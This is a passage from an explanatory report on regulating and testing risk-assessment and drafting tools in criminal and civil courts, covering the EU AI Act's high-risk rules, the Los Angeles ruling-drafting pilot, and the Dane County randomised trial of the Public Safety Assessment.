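The EU has adopted rules that apply at several of these moments. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the EU AI Act as essentially product safety legislation. The Act bans some uses of AI and treats others as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, has to meet a list of requirements before the system reaches the market. The Act applies only to AI systems, so it may not cover a fixed table of points that an officer could add up by hand.

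Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a criminal court counts as both a law enforcement authority and a judicial authority, so its tools can fall into either of two high-risk categories. The law enforcement category includes systems that assess the risk of a person offending or reoffending. The justice category covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. A tool that predicts only missed court dates, like New York City's, does not obviously assess offending, but might still fall into the justice category if it helps a judge apply bail law.

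The Act bans systems that predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits. On the European Commission's reading, the ban would usually not cover a risk score produced after arrest, because verifiable facts already link the person to an offence and the tool only supports a human assessment. The draft is less clear about a tool that uses only past criminal behaviour, which one paragraph seems to exclude from the high-risk category. This gap probably would not affect a tool like the PSA, which also uses age and the current charge.

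Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act*, the system must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
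- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or likely behaviour, and risk scoring does this. The European Commission therefore treats an AI tool that estimates reoffending for a criminal court as high-risk in every case. A provider cannot avoid this by requiring a judge to make the final decision, because human involvement does not change what the tool is for.

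The draft guidelines take a stricter approach than the one Green criticises. Adding a human decision-maker can take a case outside Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, but under the guidelines the court's system is still high-risk and the court still has all the duties that come with it.

The exemptions matter more for software that checks scores. The European Commission would exempt a program that looks for empty fields or mismatched dates in a probation officer's risk form. A program that flags possible duplicate convictions for a pretrial officer would probably be exempt too. But if the developer builds the same check into the scoring tool, and their combined output influences the decision, the check counts as part of a high-risk system. Courts that want a lighter legal burden therefore have a reason to keep the checking software separate, which would also make the check more independent.

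Software that reviews decisions afterward could qualify for the exemption under the third condition. For example, an audit program might compare completed bail decisions and flag unusual ones for a person to examine. It would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the judges, since that would be profiling. In a similar example from the European Commission, a recruitment system that detects departures from earlier hiring decisions stays high-risk because it also assesses the interviewers' personal characteristics.

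Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, which is a weakness of the arrangement. They must write down their reasoning and register the system before selling it, and authorities can ask to see this assessment. But a court that buys an "exempt" tool should read the assessment, because officials may not have examined it.

### Duties before, during and after use

According to Smuha, the provider of a high-risk system must set up a risk management process, control data quality, document how the system works and ensure that it is accurate before it reaches a court. The system must also keep automatic logs, which make later audits possible. Under Article 27, a public authority such as a court must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but the Act has no equivalent of his second stage, public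 approval.

*Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to stay aware of automation bias. None of these provisions requires a second officer to recheck each score before the judge sees it. A court could add that check or leave all oversight to the judge.

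Making judges aware of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can train judges to distrust a confident-looking score, but the court decides how many cases they hear in a morning, and the training is of little use to a judge who has three minutes for each case.

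Article 86 applies after the decision. The court or agency must explain, on request, any decision that relies on a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

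Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, as AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out, referring to the GDPR. That limit may matter less in criminal cases, where the GDPR's right does not apply, so Article 86 could fill a gap. The shoplifting suspect would learn that his missed court date raised his score, and his lawyer could then produce the hospital letter at a bail review, but he would be in jail while he waited for the explanation.

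Most of this has not yet taken effect. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A court risk tool would normally be a standalone system. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. So nobody yet knows how these duties will work in a courtroom, and the draft's strict position on risk scores could still change.

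### Whether judges can be the overseers

Courts that use high-risk systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) examined whether the judges who receive the output could do this by reviewing each output and deciding whether to follow, disregard or override it. She considered their professional duties, skills, motivations and biases. She concluded that the task is too big for judges in that position alone, and proposed involving them in oversight in a different way.

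Judges clearly have the legally required authority to reject a score, but their competence is more doubtful, given the misunderstandings in the think-aloud study. Few judges get the required support to judge a tool's accuracy, because they rarely learn how people behaved after release.

Even complete feedback would not help a single judge much. Suppose a tool assigns people at one risk level a 30% chance of a new arrest, but the true rate has fallen to 20%. A judge who releases 20 of them should expect about four new arrests instead of the six the tool predicts. Chance alone often produces a difference of two, so she could not tell that the tool was wrong. An office that collected results from 50 such judges would have 1,000 cases and should expect about 200 arrests instead of 300, a difference that would be hard to miss.

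*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly argues for dedicated oversight bodies, because individual judges may lack full control over the systems they use. Such a body could test the tool before adoption, audit it afterwards and withdraw it if necessary. But it should not tell a judge what to do with a particular score, because that would threaten her independence. Judges would still handle the facts of each case, which they are better placed to know than any oversight body. They could also report scores that look wrong, to help the body decide what to investigate first.

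### Los Angeles and the AI-drafted ruling

The order of review matters even more when software drafts rulings, because a draft gives the judge both a result and reasons for it. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot of a tool from Learned Hand that summarises legal motions and drafts tentative rulings. About half a dozen civil judges received access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Court officials said that judges must review and edit each draft before adopting it, and that AI-assisted orders would also undergo independent review before publication.

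On paper, the court has therefore arranged two checks before a ruling takes effect, but it is unclear whether it has needed them. A court spokesperson told CalMatters in May that the court was testing only on motions judges had already decided, and was months or even years away from using such a tool. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and the court refused to say whether the people involved know their cases are part of the test.

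It is sensible for the court to test the tool on old motions first, because a bad draft cannot hurt anyone there. The court can compare each draft with the ruling a judge wrote without help and look into the differences. But this test cannot show whether a draft would have changed the judge's mind. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, warned that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, and a judge outside the pilot made a similar point to the Los Angeles Times. To measure this effect, the court could give some judges the draft at the start and others only after they had written down their own conclusion.

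The EU's classification also depends partly on this order. A tool that analyses a case and drafts the judgment is high-risk, even if the judge must edit the draft. But the European Commission would exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not address, as long as it does not suggest the answers. The exempt tool leaves the first judgement to the judge, so it avoids the influence that worries Hochman.

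Other parts of the Los Angeles arrangement are weaker. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilot. The contract, worth about $314,000, also allows the tool to be used later in criminal cases, for motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. Officials would not describe in detail how they would decide whether that was safe. Green's proposal would have required them to publish this evidence before adopting the tool. The criminal courts were not using the tool, and the court's executive officer said in Learned Hand's announcement that generative AI would not make judicial decisions.

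In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) suggests that the judiciary run its own secure environment for testing advanced models. Courts could then compare several products on the same old cases without relying on vendors' claims about their accuracy.

Judges in Los Angeles do not always have to tell litigants that they used generative AI, which limits later review. They must consider disclosing it, but the policies in Los Angeles and Riverside, another county testing the tool, require disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document, according to CalMatters. A judge who changes a few sentences of an AI draft therefore need not disclose that AI was used. If the judge does not, the losing party can still appeal but will not know to look for AI errors.

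CalMatters reported that the U.S. Senate investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey for using generative AI to draft decisions that contained serious factual errors. In those cases, the judge's signature did not guarantee that someone had caught the errors before the decision was issued.

Errors of this sort can be proved. Anyone can look up a case that a ruling cites or compare its account of the facts with the file, and an appeal court can correct the result. Later review can do more for an AI-drafted ruling than for a risk score, because no one can check whether a detained person would have come to court. But review helps only if someone knows to check the ruling, and a person it keeps in jail would stay there until someone did.

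## Testing whether human control improves decisions

A court with a risk assessment tool can have the judge decide without the score, have the judge decide after seeing it, or follow the tool's recommendation in every case. Comparing the first two options shows whether the score helps, and comparing the last two shows whether human control helps. The main evidence on both comparisons comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

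### Why accuracy does not settle the question

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a judge alone is right in 70 and a tool is right in 80. They disagree in 30 cases, and the tool is right in 20 of those. If the judge sees the score and switches to the tool's answer in six of the 30, she will be right in 64 to 76 cases, depending on how many of the six she originally had right. If she switched in exactly the 20 cases where the tool was right, she would be right in 90, more than either achieves alone. The tool is 80% accurate in all of these scenarios, so a court cannot predict from its accuracy which result to expect.

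The New York simulations in which an algorithm outperformed judges do not show what happens when judges receive an algorithm's output as advice. Testing that requires giving the score to some judges and withholding it from others.

### How the Dane County trial worked

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County that assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered criminal cases in sequence, and court staff calculated the PSA for every one. Judges received a printout only for even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case joined. Court commissioners, who act as judges at first hearings in Dane County, made the decisions.

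In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. "Judge alone" therefore means only that the judge didn't have the printout. The printout summarised the person's record as well as giving a score, so the summary could have caused any difference between the two halves. Danser, Greiner and colleagues report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024) that both lawyers also received the printout. This may have changed what they argued.

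The researchers measured missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case closed, and racial fairness. They have published results from different parts of the data.

| Publication | Cases | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, August 2020 | 2,262 arrests from the first 12 months | One year |
| Academic papers, 2020 to 2025 | 1,891 cases from the same 12 months, one per person | One year |
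| Final report, January 2024 | All 30 months | Two years |

Greiner and colleagues estimated that the interim data held only about 20% of the information the trial would eventually produce, and warned that it was too early for firm conclusions. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same 1,891 interim cases in the newest publication in the table, although it appeared in September 2025, more than a year after the final report. They present their results as an illustration of their method.

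### Agreement is not influence

Staff worked out the recommendation for every case, so the researchers could count how often the judge agreed with it even in cases where she never saw it. The counts below come from Ben-Michael and colleagues, and the last two rows are calculated from those counts.

| | Judge had no printout (943 cases) | Judge had the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
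| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge made the same choice as the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its printout. Seeing the printout raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the agreement was not due to the tool's influence. A court that had only the right-hand column, which covers cases in which the judge saw the printout, would lack this comparison and might report that its judges follow the tool three-quarters of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is the rate for cases in which the judge did not have it.

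The printout changed the judge's decisions but barely changed the overall share of people who got cash bail. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, she imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These changes nearly cancelled out, so someone looking only at the overall bail rate would have concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

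Another of the interim report's clearest results was that the type and amount of bail varied less among cases with a printout. People who want similar defendants to get similar treatment may count that as a gain, but its value depends on the quality of the table that produced the recommendations. Imai, Jiang and colleagues also saw hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. Women made up only about a fifth of the cases, so those hints need checking in the full data.

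### How randomisation reveals a difference in errors

To compare the arrangements, Ben-Michael and colleagues count false negatives, here signature bonds for people who then fail to comply, and false positives, here cash bail for people who would have complied on a signature bond. Their measure of weighted error adds the two together:

weighted error = share of cases that are false negatives + k × share of cases that are false positives.

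In symbols, this is

R = Pr(Y = 1, D = 0) + k × Pr(Y = 0, D = 1),

where D is 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond, and Y is 1 if the person would fail to comply on a signature bond. As in the cut-off rule, k is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. With k = 1, the formula gives the plain share of wrong decisions.

Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can count the false positives, who are the people given cash bail who would have complied on a signature bond. But the difference in false positives between the two halves of the trial can be estimated. Random assignment makes the halves alike, so about the same share of people in each would have complied on a signature bond. Some of these people got a signature bond, and the court saw them comply. The rest got cash bail and are the false positives. If the share seen to comply is larger in one half, the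 share of false positives must be smaller there by about the same amount.

The counts of new arrests in the 2020 paper show how this works.

| Share of all cases | No printout | Printout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 22.38% | 21.31% | −1.07 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.39% | 53.06% | +0.67 points |
| Cash bail, would have complied (false positive) | unknown | unknown | −0.67 points |

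With k = 1, the judge made 1.74 fewer errors per 100 cases when she had the printout. That gap could easily be due to chance, because a rough 95% range from these counts runs from about 9 fewer errors per 100 cases to 5 or 6 more.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for factors such as age, charges and prior convictions, which usually makes estimates more precise. They found no significant difference between decisions made with and without the tool's printout in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests, either overall or within any racial or gender group they examined. In cases where the tool recommended cash bail, they found no sign that the printout made the judge better at choosing when to override that recommendation.

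The method assumes that the printout can affect the person's behaviour only through the bail decision. That may not be quite true in Dane County, because the printout also recommended a level of supervision, which the analysis leaves out. If the judge ordered closer supervision because of that recommendation, people with signature bonds in the two halves were not treated the same, and their behaviour is not strictly comparable.

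### Why the score alone can only be bounded

No court in the trial followed the tool's recommendation in every case, so the researchers had to work out what would have happened if one had. In the half without printouts, the judge and the tool agreed in 659 of the 943 cases, so replacing the judge with the tool would change only the 284 decisions where they disagreed.

In 195 of those cases, the judge gave a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail. The court saw how many of these people had a new arrest, a number written here as r. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond. The number of these people who would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, u, is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 89.

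If the court had followed the tool, the number of false negatives would have changed by u − r. The number of false positives would have changed by (195 − r) − (89 − u), or 106 − r + u. Adding the two gives the change in total errors:

106 − 2r + 2u.

If r is 60, the tool would have made anywhere from 14 fewer errors than the judge to 164 more, and the data cannot show where in that range the true figure lies. If r is below 53, or about 27% of the 195, the tool makes more errors than the judge even when u is zero. It is easier to establish that the tool produces more false positives than the judge, because this holds whenever r is below 106. Violent arrests occur in only about 5% of all cases, so r is probably small enough for that outcome that the tool does worse than the judge whatever the value of u.

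Randomisation can narrow these limits. Among people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge gave one to 89% with the printout and 85% without it. The behaviour of fewer such people is therefore hidden in the half with the printout. Because the two halves are alike, the researchers can use what they learn in one half to narrow the limits in the other.

### How the score alone performed

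Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations in every case would have produced more false positives than the judge did for all three outcomes, with no clear difference in false negatives. Whether the judge was better overall depends on k, the relative weight given to the two types of error.

| Outcome | Judge alone is clearly better if k is at least |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 |
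| New arrest | 1.78 |
| New violent arrest | 0.35 |

Below these values, neither was clearly better, and the score alone was not clearly better at any k from 0.01 to 100. The introduction to the 2024 version of the paper states that the score alone had a significantly higher overall error rate for both missed court dates and violent arrests. The detailed results support this only for violent arrests, because the overall error rate corresponds to k = 1, which is below the threshold of 1.63 for missed court dates.

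The thresholds weaken the case for the judge. A false positive here means needless cash bail, which is often less harmful than needless detention because some people can pay it. Anyone who thinks a new arrest is worse than needless bail has a k below 1, and at those values the trial does not show that the judge beats the tool on new arrests.

The table of recommendations also explains part of the result. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge without a printout imposed it in 25%. Recommending bail more often usually produces more false positives, even if the scores rank people well. This may be why the mid-Atlantic study reached the opposite conclusion. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a tool that released the same share of people, which tests only the ranking. The Dane County analysis tests the ranking together with the cut-off for recommending bail, which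 officials could have changed without changing the PSA.

The results were similar when the researchers compared the score alone with the judge who had the printout, which is the trial's most direct test of human control. In Dane County, the judge's freedom to override the table spared people unnecessary cash bail, although having the PSA did not detectably improve her decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for a simple rule for when to show the judge the PSA. For new arrests, the best rule was to show it only when the violence flag was set and both other levels were fairly high. This would have prevented about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing it. A court should be slow to adopt this rule, because the gain is small and the violence flag predicted poorly in Multnomah and Bernalillo counties.

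### A language model in place of the judge

The same method works for any system that produces a decision for each case, even one not used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an open-source language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it each person's PSA inputs, and asked for a 0 (release) or a 1 (cash bail), followed by an explanation. Llama 3 produced substantially more false positives than the judge for every outcome and in every group. Its false negatives mostly did not differ significantly from the judge's.

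This is a weak test of what language models can do. Llama 3 received only the facts that go into the PSA, while the judge had the police officer's account and could listen to two lawyers. The model had to give its answer before its reasons, so it could not work through the case first. It was also told to choose bail if the risks were "too high", without being given a cut-off. A different prompt might have produced far fewer bail decisions.

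The 2025 version of the paper did not test any newer models, so its result is not a finding about current ones. The researchers have put their data online, so others could extend the test to newer models. But a recent model's training data may have included those data, so a court would learn more by testing the model on unpublished cases of its own.

### The final results

In the final report, which covers all 30 months, Danser and colleagues found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people at risk level 5 for a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference was a rise in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19% without the printout to 30% with it.

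These changes had no measurable effect on what happened afterwards, although the county had hoped for improvements. There was a new arrest before the case closed in 28% of cases with printouts and 27% of cases without them. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations but are certain of neither. The PSA may not have separated risky from safe people well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, the share who missed court rose only modestly from one PSA level to the next. Bail may also have done little to change behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would fail to comply on a signature bond but comply on, for example, low cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either.

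If the second explanation is right, better predictions could hardly have changed the outcomes. At level 5, the printout moved 13 of every 100 people from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, fewer than one person in 100 behaves differently, which is too few for the trial to detect. A tool could therefore improve a judge's guesses about who will comply without reducing missed court dates or arrests, because the court's main response to a high score would not work.

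### Observational studies

Studies without random assignment have reported larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which combined 22 observational studies of what happened when courts and correctional agencies used risk tools. The odds ratio was 0.63 for being locked up and 0.85 for reoffending. If 40% of people would otherwise have been locked up, an odds ratio of 0.63 lowers that to about 30%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reductions small, but locking up ten fewer people in every hundred would matter a great deal to a jail. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

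A second review, by Lawson and colleagues (2024), examined 21 articles on race and ethnicity and found little evidence that the tools had a disparate impact. It also found few high-quality studies, so this result is closer to an absence of evidence than to a finding that the tools are fair.

An observational study can overstate a risk tool's effect if other policies change at the same time. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, changed several policies when it replaced an older tool with the PSA in 2014. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the research organisation MDRC, found that the reforms reduced the use of money bail and the number of people held in jail. Guilty pleas and convictions also fell, perhaps because people have less reason to plead guilty when they are not in jail. MDRC found no evidence that the reforms affected missed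 court dates or new charges.

MDRC found that most of the change in release conditions after Mecklenburg County adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2014 happened at a step before staff had completed the PSA report. The PSA could therefore have had at most a small effect on how judges set conditions, although a simple before-and-after comparison would make it look like a success. The reforms as a whole may well have been worthwhile, but a county that copied only the tool would probably miss most of the benefit. The comparison also can't show the effect of giving judges a score for the first time, because Mecklenburg's judges already had one from an older tool.

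Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research up to 2025 that AI decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on pre-trial and sentencing decisions. That is a fair summary of the better studies. Kentucky and the mid-Atlantic city are partial exceptions because recommendations there had a sizeable effect on whom judges released, at least for a time. In Kentucky, the change came with a law that made release the default, which influences judges more strongly than a printed recommendation alone.

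### What one county and one tool cannot show

The Dane County result is a poor guide to other tools. A tool built on local cases might separate high-risk from low-risk people better than the PSA did there, and a table with a different cut-off would have produced different recommendations from the same scores.

It also depends heavily on Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted most of the hearings and doubted the table of recommendations. Someone who trusted the table might have followed it more often, with better or worse results. The studies of other courts found large differences between judges, which a trial with mostly one decision-maker cannot measure.

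Hanson may also have learned from the printouts. After seeing a few hundred, a judge probably knows which facts the PSA counts and can roughly guess the level without one. That would make the two halves of the trial more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. The academic papers use only each person's first case, which prevents a judge from using a remembered score at the same person's next hearing, but she could still learn how the tool works.

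The judge in Dane County was choosing only between a signature bond and cash bail, and already chose a signature bond in three-quarters of cases without the printout. In a court that detains most people, a score that identifies low-risk defendants could change more decisions. The RAND comparison, in which judges who followed release recommendations freed far more people with no rise in reoffending, suggests that such courts exist, though it was not randomised.

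### A test that a court could run

A court can learn more than Dane County did if it records the judge's decision twice in every case. The judge first reads the file, hears the lawyers and enters a provisional decision, along with any important fact that the score leaves out. Software then shows the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In both halves, the judge then confirms or changes the decision. The cases without the score provide a necessary comparison, because judges sometimes change their minds on reflection and the court might otherwise attribute those changes to the score.

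The two entries distinguish agreement with the tool from influence by it in individual cases. A judge whose provisional decision already matched the recommendation was not following the tool, but one who changed her decision after seeing the score probably was, provided that such changes are less common in the other half of cases. Some judges may be reluctant to change an answer they have written down, so the court could also show the score at the start in a smaller third group of cases and compare the results.

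Several judges should take part, and the court should compare each judge's provisional decisions early and late in the study. If these decisions move closer to the tool's recommendations over time, the judge is learning to predict the recommendations, and the later cases will understate the tool's effect.

The court should fix and publish its outcomes, follow-up period and values of k before the first hearing. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can choose a different outcome or weight afterwards. The outcomes should include days in jail as well as missed court dates and arrests, because cash bail mainly harms people who cannot pay it and so stay in jail. The table of recommendations has to stay the same throughout the test, because changing it effectively changes the tool being tested.

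The number of cases a test needs depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose 27% of people have a new arrest, as in the half of the Dane County trial without printouts. A court then needs about 2,300 cases in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall to 25%, it needs about 15,000 cases, which many counties would need years to collect.

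The judges' provisional entries make a smaller trial possible, limited to cases where the entry and the software's recommendation differ. The score can improve decisions mainly in these cases, which made up about 30% of the total in Dane County. If the whole effect falls on them, a drop of 2 points overall is a drop of nearly 7 points among them. Detecting that would take about 1,270 disagreements, or some 4,200 hearings. The comparison is fair because judges make their provisional entries before seeing the score. The trial would miss effects on cases where the judge and the software already agreed, for example if a matching score led the judge to set higher bail.

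The court also needs a rule for when to stop the trial. An independent panel could examine the results after each quarter of the cases. If it applied the usual 5% standard all four times, a score with no effect would have about a 13% chance of appearing to have one. A common solution is to stop early only for a difference that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials, and to keep the 5% standard for the final analysis. The panel should be able to stop the trial if the score is clearly increasing days in jail, even if arrests are falling, unless that trade is acceptable under the published weights.

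If the results at the trial's end date rule out an improvement large enough to matter, the court should stop using the score. If the results are still too uncertain, the court can extend the trial but should not adopt the score by default in the meantime. Dane County's researchers expected to deliver their final report in mid-2022 but delivered it in January 2024. By then, the PSA's publisher had advised the county to replace the table that the trial had tested.
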